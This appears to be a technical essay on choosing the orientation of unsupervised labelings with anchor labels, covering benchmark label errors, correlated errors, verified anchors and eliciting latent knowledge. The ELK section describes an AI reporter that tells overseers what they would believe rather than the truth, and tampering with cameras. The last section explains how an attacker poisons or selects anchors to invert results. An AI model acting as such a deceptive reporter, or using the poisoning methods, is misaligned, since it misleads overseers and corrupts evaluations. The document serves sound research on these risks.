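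SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark in which AI systems modify existing software and automated tests grade the result. Some tests rejected correct work because they enforced details that the instructions never mentioned, and others passed incomplete work because they checked too little. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 tasks (27.4 percent) as broken. Experienced software engineers, five per task, classed 249 (34.1 percent) as broken.

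Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, but the agent review found only 72.6 percent unbroken, so at least 7.7 percent were both broken and passed. By the engineers' count, it was at least 14.4 percent.

These overall rates don't show how errors are spread across subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) manually rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to create a corrected set called MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions contain an error, but in virology the figure was 57 percent. They counted unclear questions and questions with several right answers as well as wrong keys, so 57 percent is an upper limit on the share of wrong labels in virology. Even so, the average is a very poor estimate of virology's error rate.

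### What the direction of errors does to a vote

A wrong answer key mostly causes true statements to be mislabeled. If the key to a problem is wrong, the correct solution gets labeled "false", while incorrect solutions are usually still correctly labeled "false".

The choice of items therefore changes the anchor error rate. If 42 percent of keys are wrong and every anchor is on a correct solution, the anchor error rate e is 0.42. For a labeling that is 90 percent accurate, Hoeffding's bound then shows that 366 anchors are enough to keep the risk of inversion under 5 percent. If half of the anchors are on incorrect solutions instead, e falls to about 0.21 and 28 anchors are enough.

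This calculation still assumes independent errors, and the audits are not enough to confirm that assumption. An answer key contains one answer per question, so checking it measures how often that answer is wrong but not how often other experts would have made the same mistake.

### Human labels in the author-gender task

Human labels can be very inaccurate when people find a task hard, as in the blog-post task that Wen and colleagues gave to five annotators. The annotators were right on only 53.8 percent of the 48 training examples and 60 percent of the 100 test examples. A model trained on ICM's labels reached 79.7 percent accuracy, against 80.5 percent for one trained on the true answers.

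The 53.8 percent must be an average over annotators, because no whole number of correct answers out of 48 gives that figure. If all five labeled every example, they produced 240 labels, and 129 correct ones would give 53.75 percent.

Suppose we use one such label for each of the 48 training examples to orient a labeling with a = 0.8. The agreement rate is only 0.523, so we expect about 25 anchors to agree with the correct orientation and 23 to disagree. The vote picks the wrong orientation about 32 percent of the time and ties about 11 percent of the time. If a coin toss breaks ties, the risk of inversion is about 38 percent, even when the errors are independent.

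The estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 48 examples. If accuracy were 60 percent, as on the test set, the risk would be about 20 percent instead of 38. If annotators' errors were independent, taking the majority label of five annotators on each example would raise the accuracy of the anchors from 53.8 to 57.1 percent and lower the risk to about 28 percent. But if the annotators rely on the same stereotypes about how men and women write, they will misjudge the same posts, and the majority will be little better than a single annotator.

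A check for contradictions would not have revealed the problem, because people who consistently apply the same wrong rule agree with themselves and each other.

### Why many anchors can count as few

The correlation ρ measures how strongly anchors in the same task tend to go wrong together, across many labeling tasks that each have their own anchors. If ρ = 0, knowing that one anchor disagrees with the correct orientation doesn't help predict whether another anchor in the same task does. If ρ = 1, the anchors in a task either all agree with the correct orientation or all disagree with it.

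When every pair of anchors has the same correlation, the variance of the average vote is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for n independent anchors. The anchors are therefore only as informative about the average as a smaller, independent sample:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use this formula when they interview several people from one household or village. For 100 anchors with ρ = 0.1, it gives an effective size of 100/10.9, or about 9. Adding more anchors can never raise the effective size above 1/ρ.

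| Correlation ρ | 10 anchors count as | 100 anchors count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Asking one language model the same question repeatedly is an extreme case of shared mistakes, because repetition averages out the randomness in its answers but not its misconceptions. Wen and colleagues sampled ten labels per example from OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained Llama models on the majority label. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, this training gave 81.9 percent accuracy, compared with 92.0 percent for training on the reference answers. The experiment did not isolate the cause of the gap, but it shows that majority labels from one model can be much less accurate than reference answers.

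Majority voting can also carry shared mistakes into the reference answers. For Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot responses, Wen and colleagues treat the majority of four human labels as correct. If three of the four people prefer a response for the same bad reason, other labels are still scored against their choice.

The effective sample size can make a vote look safer than it is, because it describes how much the average vote varies but not how often it ends up on the wrong side. With an average agreement rate of 0.82, a vote of nine independent anchors gives the wrong sign about 1.2 percent of the time. A set of 100 anchors with ρ = 0.1 has an effective sample size of about nine, so we might expect roughly the same risk. But if the anchors agree at a rate of 85 percent in 95 percent of tasks and only 29 percent in the rest, the average is still about 0.82 and ρ is still about 0.1, yet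 the vote gives the wrong sign in nearly all of the bad tasks. The risk is then about 5 percent, four times the estimate.

### The floor on risk

On some tasks, most labelers have the answer backwards. Adding anchors makes the vote more likely to be wrong on these tasks, even as it becomes more reliable on the rest. If these tasks make up 5 percent of the total, the risk of choosing the wrong orientation levels off at 5 percent as anchors are added.

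In the table below, the labeling has a = 0.9. In the middle column, errors are independent, with e = 0.1 in every task. In the last column, 5 percent of tasks have e = 0.9 instead.

| Anchors | Risk when e is always 0.1 | Risk when 5% of tasks have e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 11 | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| 21 | 0.04% | 5.0% |
| 101 | practically zero | 5.0% |

The average error rate in the last column is 14 percent. If errors at that rate were independent, Hoeffding's bound would require 28 anchors to get the risk below 1 percent. But the errors are concentrated in a few tasks, so no number of anchors is enough.

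Stopping at a vote margin doesn't protect against a shared mistake either. For q = 0.82, the risk at a margin of 4 rises from 0.23 percent to about 5.2 percent if we allow for a 5 percent chance that the labelers have the task backwards. At a margin of 40, the risk would still be about 5 percent. Once the margin is more than a few votes, the remaining risk comes almost entirely from the possibility of a shared misconception.

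Research on jury theorems has found the same limit. Under Condorcet's theorem, the probability of a correct majority approaches one as the jury grows, provided that jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time. Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showed that a majority can still do better than a single juror when votes are correlated, as long as the correlation is low enough. With correlated votes, however, a larger jury no longer guarantees near certainty.

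*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains where that promise fails. In its model, the facts of a case produce a body of evidence, and each juror interprets that evidence independently. Adding jurors averages out mistakes of interpretation but cannot correct misleading evidence, so as the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For anchor labels, the shared evidence might be a textbook or a search result that all the labelers consulted.

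Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, let jurors' competence vary from problem to problem. Votes may then be independent on any given problem, even though they are correlated across problems. A large jury is almost certainly right on problems where jurors tend to be right more than half the time, and almost certainly wrong on problems where they tend to be right less than half the time. The 5 percent of bad tasks in the table are of the second kind.

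Errors that the anchors share with the unsupervised labeling raise the agreement rate. With a = 0.9 and e = 0.1, agreement rises from 0.82 when errors are independent to 1 when the labeling and the anchors are wrong on exactly the same items. This overlap makes inversion less likely, but it also means high agreement is not evidence of high accuracy. In the worst case, the labeling and the anchors both match what people believe instead of what is true.

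### One vote for everything or one per subject

A misconception often affects one subject and leaves others alone. Whether it then does any damage depends on how widely the votes are pooled.

Suppose there are ten subjects of equal size with three anchors each. The anchors in nine subjects are all correct, but a common misconception has made all three wrong in the tenth. Suppose also that the labeling is correct on all 30 anchored items. A single vote over all the subjects picks the correct orientation by 27 to 3. With a separate vote for each subject, nine are oriented correctly and the tenth is inverted, each by 3 to 0. If a = 0.9 in every subject, that inversion lowers the overall accuracy from 90 to 82 percent.

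The single vote is possible only if the labeling ties the subjects together, so that "true" in chemistry and "true" in history belong to the same group. If each subject is a separate block with its own arbitrary sign, adding up their votes is meaningless. If the method ties subjects together incorrectly, a single vote can orient nine subjects correctly and invert the tenth, even when every anchor in the tenth is correct.

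The choice therefore depends on whether the connection or the anchors are more likely to fail. Suppose labelers have 10 percent of subjects backwards, with e = 0.9 in those subjects and 0.1 in the others. Three anchors per subject then give the wrong sign in about 17 percent of subjects, and unlimited anchors would reduce this to 10 percent. If the connection between a subject and the rest fails less often than that, the single vote is better, provided the labelers are right in most of the other subjects.

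We can also combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose past experience makes us 95 percent confident that the connection holds for a given subject, or odds of 19 to 1. The other nine subjects settle the overall orientation, but all three anchors in this subject disagree with it. If errors are independent and q = 0.82, each disagreement divides the odds by 4.56. The odds that the connection holds fall to 0.2 to 1, so we should reverse the subject.

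Allowing for a 10 percent chance that the labelers have this subject backwards changes the decision. Three disagreements are now much less surprising even if the connection holds, so together they divide the odds by only 8.2. The odds remain 2.3 to 1 in favor of the connection, and we should keep the overall orientation. More anchors from the same labelers would not change this decision, because a unanimous vote of any size can divide the odds by at most 9.

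MMLU shows that subjects can differ this much. If all the virology errors were wrong labels, e would be 0.57, and a separate vote on virology would tend to invert that subject's labeling. A vote across all subjects, where the average error rate is at most 6.49 percent, would favor the correct orientation by a wide margin.

### Labelers with different training

Choosing labelers who learned the subject in different ways can reduce shared errors. Suppose 100 labelers come from ten schools, ten from each, and the correlation is 0.1 within a school and 0.02 between schools. The variance factor is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.02 = 3.7, so the 100 anchors count as about 27 independent ones. If all the labelers came from one school, they would count as about 9.

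Polling several groups of labelers can also lower the floor on risk. Suppose three groups each have a 5 percent chance of having a task backwards, and each group casts one vote after polling many members. If the groups' misconceptions are independent, the chance that at least two groups are wrong is about 0.7 percent. But if half of the misconceptions come from a source that all three groups trust, that source alone sets a floor of 2.5 percent, and the total risk is about 2.7 percent. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the shared source, and adding more groups that use it would not remove that risk.

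The benchmark audits suggest that different kinds of reviewers notice different errors. Epoch AI found many errors through an AI-assisted review of problems that mathematicians had already vetted. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers caught some things that the AI agents missed. The engineers found tests that checked too little in 9.4 percent of the tasks, while the agents found them in 4.1 percent. OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' error categories in 74 percent of cases.

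An AI labeler can make the same mistakes as human labelers, because language models learn from text that people wrote, including its misconceptions. Different models can also share mistakes with each other, because they train on much of the same text. Someone who combines human and AI anchors should therefore use items with known answers to estimate how correlated the labelers' errors are.

### The surprisingly popular answer

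Labelers who know the right answer sometimes also know that most people get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most popular one.

Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect most others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect many others to say yes. Since both groups predict a large "yes" vote, the actual share of "no" votes is higher than predicted, and the rule correctly picks "no".

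An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65 percent say yes when it is not. People know these two percentages, initially consider both possibilities equally likely, and treat their own impression as evidence. By Bayes' rule, those who say yes give a 58 percent probability to Philadelphia being the capital, and those who say no give it 22 percent. Each group predicts the "yes" vote by weighting the two percentages by these probabilities, so those who say yes predict 79.5 percent and those who say no predict 70.6 percent. The average prediction is about 76 percent, well above the actual 65 percent.

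The predictions must fall between 65 and 90 percent because each is a mixture of the two. The actual vote is at one end of this range, so the average prediction errs toward the other end. The method works whenever the correct answer gets more votes than it would if it were wrong, even if it doesn't get a majority.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Across these, it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2 percent fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. The gain may not be the same on other material. If the 21.3 percent reduction applied to anchors with an error rate of 20 percent, the rate would fall to about 16 percent, and the number of anchors needed for a labeling with a = 0.9 would fall from 27 to 20 by Hoeffding's bound. That would be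 useful, but most of the wrong anchors would still be wrong.

The rule also needs many people per item. In the Pennsylvania example, it picks the wrong answer less than 4 percent of the time with 50 people, but 43 percent of the time with five. A majority vote is wrong about 98 percent of the time with 50 people and 76 percent with five. Buying 50 labels and 50 predictions for each anchor makes sense only if a few good anchors are enough.

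It can also fail outright if people predict others' answers badly. Suppose those who know about Harrisburg assume almost everyone else does too, and predict a "yes" vote of only 20 percent. If the others predict 75 percent, the average prediction is about 56 percent. The actual "yes" vote of 65 percent is higher than predicted, so the rule wrongly selects "yes." Psychologists use the term false consensus effect for this tendency to overestimate how many people share one's view.

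A misconception is harder to correct when no minority of labelers knows better. If 90 percent of people would call a number prime because of how it looks, whether or not it is prime, the vote contains no information about the truth. Accurate predictions of the vote would match it, apart from small chance differences. The rule can recover the truth only if at least a minority of the labelers know it.

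### Verified anchors

A verified anchor gets its label from a check that does not depend on labelers' opinions, such as a proof or a measurement. If the check is sound, a popular misconception does not affect it. A few verified anchors can therefore orient the labeling correctly even when thousands of labelers share the same mistake.

With a = 0.9, each correct, independent anchor that agrees with an orientation multiplies the odds in its favor by 9, so a margin of two anchors gives odds of 81 to 1. If labelers have 5 percent of tasks backwards, even an unlimited number of their opinions gives odds of at most 19 to 1. If two verified anchors support one orientation and a thousand opinions support the other, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favor of the orientation the anchors support.

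However, the check has to establish the right thing. The SWE-bench Pro audit found test suites that incomplete work could pass. Some claims are also hard to verify. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts review each question, compared its answer with repeated attempts by several AI models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They still could not settle 689 of the 2,500 questions. Some of these needed specialist knowledge the reviewers lacked, and the experts continued to disagree on others.

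Anchors are often easiest to verify in subjects where misconceptions are least likely, such as arithmetic. Those anchors help with a disputed medical claim only if the labeling reliably links the two subjects. In the ten-subject example, three ordinary anchors left each subject with a 17 percent risk of inversion when labelers had a tenth of the subjects backwards. Three verified anchors within a subject would reduce its risk to 2.8 percent, so verification is most useful in the subjects where labelers are most likely to share a mistake.

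## When wrong anchors select a different coherent labeling

When the data support several coherent labelings, wrong anchors can cause redirection even if they get the sign right.

### Two labelings that agree on nine items in ten

Suppose an unsupervised method produces two candidate labelings of a large set of statements. For simplicity, assume labeling T is right on every item. Labeling H follows common belief. People are right about most things, so H agrees with T on 90 percent of the items. H can be as coherent as T, because someone who believes a myth usually also rejects its negation and accepts what follows from it.

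Only discriminating anchors, those on items where T and H disagree, affect the choice between them. Of 20 anchors on random items, about two will be discriminating, and there is a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) that none will be.

Now suppose the labelers hold the common belief and so mislabel the contested items. Each wrong label agrees with H. The table shows how many of 20 anchors agree with each labeling and with its mirror image when exactly two anchors discriminate.

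| Labeling | Labelers know the truth | Labelers hold the common belief |
|---|---|---|
| T | 20 | 18 |
| H | 18 | 20 |
| H reversed | 2 | 0 |
| T reversed | 0 | 2 |

The sign is easy to settle because neither mirror image matches more than two anchors. But T and H are only two votes apart, so an attacker who controlled the two anchor labels that distinguish them could switch the outcome.

If the labelers hold the common belief, H wins whenever at least one anchor discriminates. Otherwise T and H tie.

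| Anchors | Discriminating anchors, on average | Chance that none discriminates | Chance that H wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Adding more anchors therefore makes the error more certain. If we know the sign and choose between T and H by coin toss, the expected accuracy is 95 percent. Using 20 of these anchors to choose instead, and tossing a coin only for ties, lowers it to 90.6 percent.

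Redirection of this kind is harder to notice than inversion. Anyone who reads a few labels can see that an inverted labeling with 10 percent accuracy is wrong, whereas H is 90 percent accurate and matches every anchor. All of H's errors fall on items where people are mistaken, which may be the items that motivated the use of an unsupervised method.

H can win even when the labelers are not unanimous. Suppose 70 percent of them hold the common belief, the rest know the truth, and each anchor comes from a different person. With 20 anchors, H wins 57 percent of the time, T wins 16 percent, and they tie 27 percent. With 200 anchors, H wins about 96 percent of the time.

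When labelers are unanimous, more labels from them don't help identify which candidate is T, because every discriminating anchor agrees with the same candidate whether the labelers know the truth or share a mistake. If the labelers are right about contested items in 30 percent of such cases, that candidate has a 30 percent chance of being T, however many anchors discriminate. The other candidate would then be the better choice, but only if we already know that one of the two follows the truth.

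### Why easy anchors leave the choice open

Using only items that labelers are sure to get right reduces the error rate, but it also removes the anchors that discriminate between T and H. If T and H differ on only 1 percent of the easy items, 20 random easy anchors have an 82 percent chance of including none that discriminate. A 95 percent chance of including at least one requires 299 easy anchors, compared with 29 anchors drawn from all the items. T and H never differ on items that everybody gets right, so such anchors can't distinguish them, however many are used.

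Anchors on easy items are reliable, but they rarely distinguish one coherent labeling from another. The anchors that do are on items that people tend to get wrong.

Anyone who has both labelings can easily find the contested items by comparing the two, without any anchor labels. A set of 10,000 statements would have 1,000 contested items, and one correct label on any of them would identify T.

Real candidate labelings are rarely perfect, so one anchor label may not be enough to choose between them. With two classes, exactly one candidate is right on each contested item. If the better candidate is right on 80 percent of these items, picking the candidate that matches more of seven correct anchors on them carries about a 3 percent risk of error. If a tenth of the anchor labels are wrong, independently, the better candidate's agreement rate with the anchors on contested items falls to 0.74,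 and keeping the risk below 5 percent takes 11 anchors. Few anchors are needed, but it is difficult to get labels on contested items that are right more often than not.

### The human simulator

The same dilemma appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions, and people choose among the forecasts. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the forecast video would look fine even though the diamond was gone. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

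Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a "reporter", an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training examples are simple situations in which people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on them:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms.
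- The human simulator takes the forecast video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

The direct translator corresponds to T and the human simulator to H. If all the tampering in the training examples is obvious, the two give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ once an AI tampers in ways people can't detect, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

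When the direct translator and the human simulator otherwise fit the training labels equally well, a single labeling mistake is enough to favor the simulator. If one of 10,000 training labels is wrong because a person misread the video, only the human simulator matches that label. Christiano and colleagues call the simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because people produced the labels by watching videos.

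"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also looks for ways to favor the direct translator without better labels. One idea uses correlations between answers. Suppose the action plan contains a step that helps to corrupt the camera, but people do not understand its significance. The predictor gives a 49 percent chance of tampering and a 1 percent chance that the system really protects the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and real protection about equally likely. Averaged over all the forecasts, the human simulator therefore reports each about 25 percent of the time. It almost never reports both together, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide 6 percent of the time. The direct translator reports 49 percent and 1 percent, without this dependence.

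Training could penalize the suspicious correlation, but a reporter could start from the human simulator's answers and adjust them until the correlation disappears, which may take less computation than direct translation.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. This should count against a human simulator, whose answers depend only on what the camera shows. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, so its answers vary without becoming more truthful.

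Researchers still treat the problem as open. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue that the difficulty arises with questions about variables hidden from the person asking. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight that ranges from poor to good, telling it how good the oversight is, and asking at deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This could teach the model that some labels reflect a weak evaluator's beliefs. But if all the real evaluators share a misconception, their labels cannot show whether the model also attributes that misconception to the ideal evaluator.

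### Probes that followed another concept

Experiments on language models confirm that unsupervised methods can select a coherent labeling other than the intended one. None of these experiments varied the number of wrong anchors, so they did not test the percentages calculated above for T and H.

One experiment by Farquhar and colleagues comes close to testing anchors that do not discriminate between labelings. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to choose between two topics for each text in DBpedia, a collection of short texts on 14 kinds of topic. The prompt included examples answered by a character again called Alice. She disliked capitalism, so she answered incorrectly when the text was about a company and correctly otherwise. Half of the test texts were about companies, so a labeling that followed the correct topic and one that followed Alice would agree on one half and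 disagree on the other.

Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, and chose each probe's sign using only non-company texts. The probes did well on those texts, but almost half of them predicted Alice's wrong answers on the company texts. A thousand more correct anchors on non-company texts could not have distinguished these probes from the good ones. Five correct anchors drawn at random from all the texts would have included at least one that could tell them apart 97 percent of the time.

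The result depended on the method. Two other unsupervised methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), mostly kept to the correct topic. PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

A rival concept can be a random word rather than an opinion. When Farquhar and colleagues ended each movie-review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the unsupervised methods fell to 50 percent accuracy on the review's sentiment. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes tracked the random word instead. Ordinary wording matters too. On TruthfulQA, telling the model to interpret questions literally raised accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. Without reliable labels on contested items, a user could not tell which prompt gave the better labeling.

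Canavan and colleagues tested more methods, using Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks with competing concepts. For grade-school math problems, they gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution and asked which was better. They then added a remark attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they instead added punctuation to a random solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its verb tense, most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the model represents the professor's opinion more prominently than the other features.

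The failures were larger when the competing concept was part of the material. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for factual correctness and, separately, for political stance. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes followed political leaning more closely than correctness. In a second test, on comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. All the methods except one based on repeated prompting followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

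These failures are redirections. Canavan and colleagues chose each unsupervised probe's direction with the true labels, so inversion cannot explain the scores.

Probes trained with both the CCS loss on the task and labels from an easy dataset of number-size comparisons also failed on LIAR. The easy labels were correct, but a probe could fit them while still sorting political statements by their politics.

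The PCA ensembles did better on LIAR. They combined 128 or 256 directions, and one version gave more weight to those that performed well on the easy number comparisons. A direction with an AUROC of 0.8 on that task gets about 20 times the weight of one that performs at chance. Another version set the weights by agreement among the probes, without any labels, so the easy labels may not account for all of the improvement. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), reports that the PCA ensemble avoided the rival concept on LIAR but not on the news comments. It also reports that repeated prompting, applied to political opinions with no correct answer, ended up marking all the liberal ones as correct.

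### Models trained to make systematic errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make rule-based mistakes when "Bob" appeared. For example, when asked whether a city is the capital of its region, Bob says yes if it is the region's largest city. When checking addition, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They produced 96 such models from 8 base models and 12 datasets.

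In the main test, they trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's, to see whether a probe would still match the truth when the model's output did not. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's knowledge each probe recovered. An AUROC of 0.53, the average for probes trained on Bob's answers, counted as 0 percent, and 0.87, the average for probes trained on the truth, counted as 100 percent. The best supervised probe reached 0.79, recovering 75 percent of the gap.

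Correct, easy anchors therefore led to a mostly truthful labeling on harder questions. But the anchors alone did not determine this, because the truth and the model's trained answers coincide in Alice's examples and the training labels fit both. Which one a probe followed depended on the layer it read. When the name changed to Bob, probes in the models' middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

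When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS and a PCA-based method on Alice's easy questions, each recovered 54 percent of the gap. Training on all the data, including Bob's, introduced the rival concept and reduced recovery to 15 percent for CCS (an AUROC of about 0.58) and 36 percent for the PCA-based method (about 0.65). Alice's labels were correct, but they set only the sign, so they could not recover a concept that the probe had failed to find.

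Mallen and colleagues also tested a way to flag Bob's answers without labeled examples of his mistakes. They measured how far probe outputs on other questions departed from the normal pattern on Alice's easy questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could show where a model's answers deserve less trust, but it would not supply the right answers.

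The setting is favorable in one respect, because the base models had learned most of what they knew before fine-tuning added a rule for making mistakes. A misconception that a model absorbs throughout its original training may be harder to separate from the truth.

### Where reliable discriminating anchors could come from

Experts can help if they are more accurate than the crowd on the contested items, but their overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they are. Suppose T and H agree on 90 of 100 items. One expert labels all 90 correctly but only 4 of the 10 contested items, so is 94 percent accurate. Another labels 82 of the 90 and all 10 contested items correctly, so is 92 percent accurate. The second expert is less accurate overall but would select T, while the first would tend to select H. One should choose between such experts by testing them on contested questions with known answers.

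Proofs cover few subjects, so they can rule out H without ruling out a third labeling that follows the truth in mathematics and common belief in medicine. This hybrid agrees with every mathematical proof. The combined probes on LIAR could mix labelings in the same way.

Measurements cover more subjects, provided they record the fact itself and not just its appearance. The camera in the vault example is a measuring device too. Christiano and colleagues favor using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might fool them all.

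Later outcomes can settle predictions, such as whether a drug will reduce deaths in a trial. If 2 percent of 1,000 contested claims resolve within a year, they provide 20 discriminating anchors, which is plenty for choosing between T and H. But the claims that resolve quickly may differ from the rest. Somebody must also observe the outcome correctly. In the vault example, people see video of what happens after the actions, but a tampered camera still fools them.

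### A short list and a few verified points

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives a general theory for producing candidates separately from choosing among them. Of n data points, a share α comes from the true distribution, and the rest can be anything, including data that an adversary chose. If α is one half, the false data may be an exact copy of the real data, shifted to another place. No method could then tell which half is real, but a method could still report both possibilities.

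They use two definitions:

- A problem is (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is accurate to within ε.
- In the semi-verified model, the learner also receives k verified points that are guaranteed to come from the true distribution.

The two models are closely related. Given m candidates, on the order of log m verified points should be enough to choose among them. To see why, suppose that one candidate labeling is exactly right and that we can always find an item on which half of the remaining candidates say true and half say false. Each verified label then removes half of them, so log₂ m labels leave one. Random items are less efficient. If every wrong candidate differs from the truth on a share δ of the items, the chance that any of them survives k random verified anchors is at most (m − 1)(1 − δ)^k. For δ = 0.1 and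 a 5 percent risk, this gives the last column:

| Candidates m | Verified anchors on well-chosen items | Verified anchors on random items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 29 |
| 16 | 4 | 55 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 95 |

Conversely, a method that needs k verified points can produce a list of answers without any verified points. It draws random groups of k points from the untrusted data and treats each group as if it were verified. With α = 0.25 and k = 3, a group contains only genuine points with probability 1/64. A 95 percent chance that at least one group is entirely genuine therefore requires about 190 groups, which give a list of about 190 answers.

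This theory helps answer an objection from Farquhar and colleagues. Burns suggested that a model might contain only a few features resembling truth, so that one could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text. The number of candidates alone would be manageable, since ten well-chosen verified anchors can decide among a thousand. The problem is more serious if the list omits the true labeling T or contains labelings very close to it. For 1,024 candidates that each differ from the truth on one item in a thousand, the bound for random anchors rises from 95 to about 9,900.

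### When the verified points are wrong

The guarantee in the semi-verified model depends on every verified label being correct. If we discard every candidate that contradicts a verified label, a single wrong label permanently removes T. With ten labels that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, the chance of keeping T is only 60 percent. Replacing each label with a majority of three independent checks reduces the chance of losing T from 40 to about 7 percent. But if the checks share a source of error, they can all contradict T, and H may be the only candidate left.

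The guarantee can also fail when every verified label is correct. It assumes that the verified points come from the true distribution, which here means that they represent all the items. A set of only easy items violates this assumption because it includes too few contested items or none, so its labels may not distinguish the right labeling from another coherent one.

Accurate verified points also can't improve a poor list. For the standard problem of finding the center of a bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions, earlier efficient algorithms produced short lists in which even the best answer had an error of order √log(1/α). Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can bring the error down to any chosen ε. The required length is

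L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

and they prove that no method can do substantially better. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions. Choosing from the list takes on the order of log L/ε² trusted points, or log²(1/α)/ε⁴.

Ignoring constant factors, α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1 require about 19,000 trusted points. Averaging trusted points alone would take about 100 per dimension, so the list saves trusted data only above roughly 190 dimensions. These results concern the center of a distribution and apply to labelings of statements only by analogy. Chen and colleagues also still assume that every trusted point is an independent draw from the true distribution. If all the trusted points came from a cloud centered somewhere else, selection would favor the candidate closest to that center, and a longer list would only add wrong candidates that could be selected.

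## How few poisoned anchors change the result

Honest mistakes in anchor labels occur by chance or through a shared misconception, but an attacker can choose which anchors to mislabel in order to change the result. The attack budget is the smallest number of anchor labels an attacker must control to make the result wrong.

### What an attacker can know and do

An attacker may be able to change existing anchor labels, add new ones, remove some, or choose which items are labeled. We assume that the attacker can't alter the unsupervised labeling, and that the person running the vote doesn't know which anchors are poisoned.

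An attacker who knows the labeling can reverse the result with far fewer changes. Suppose 82 of 100 anchors agree with the correct orientation. An attacker who can see which ones agree will mislabel only those, and 33 changes reverse the vote. An attacker who can't see the labeling has to pick anchors blindly and will sometimes flip one that already disagreed, making it agree, so that attacker needs more than 50 changes on average. If only 58 anchors agree, the informed attacker needs 9 changes, while the blind one still needs more than 50. However, keeping the labeling secret is weak protection, because anyone who can run the same unsupervised method on the same data can probably reproduce the groups.

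An attacker who chooses which items become anchors may not need any wrong labels. A labeling that is 90 percent accurate on 1,000 items gets 100 of them wrong. If the attacker knows which 100, picks 21 of them as anchors and labels them correctly, every anchor disagrees with the correct orientation. The vote then inverts the labeling by 21 to 0, and rechecking the anchor labels would find no errors.

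### Reading the budget from the vote margin

Changing one agreeing anchor takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so it lowers the vote margin by two. Adding a disagreeing anchor or removing an agreeing one lowers it by one. To reverse a margin of d, an attacker therefore needs

changed labels: ⌊d/2⌋ + 1

added or removed labels: d + 1

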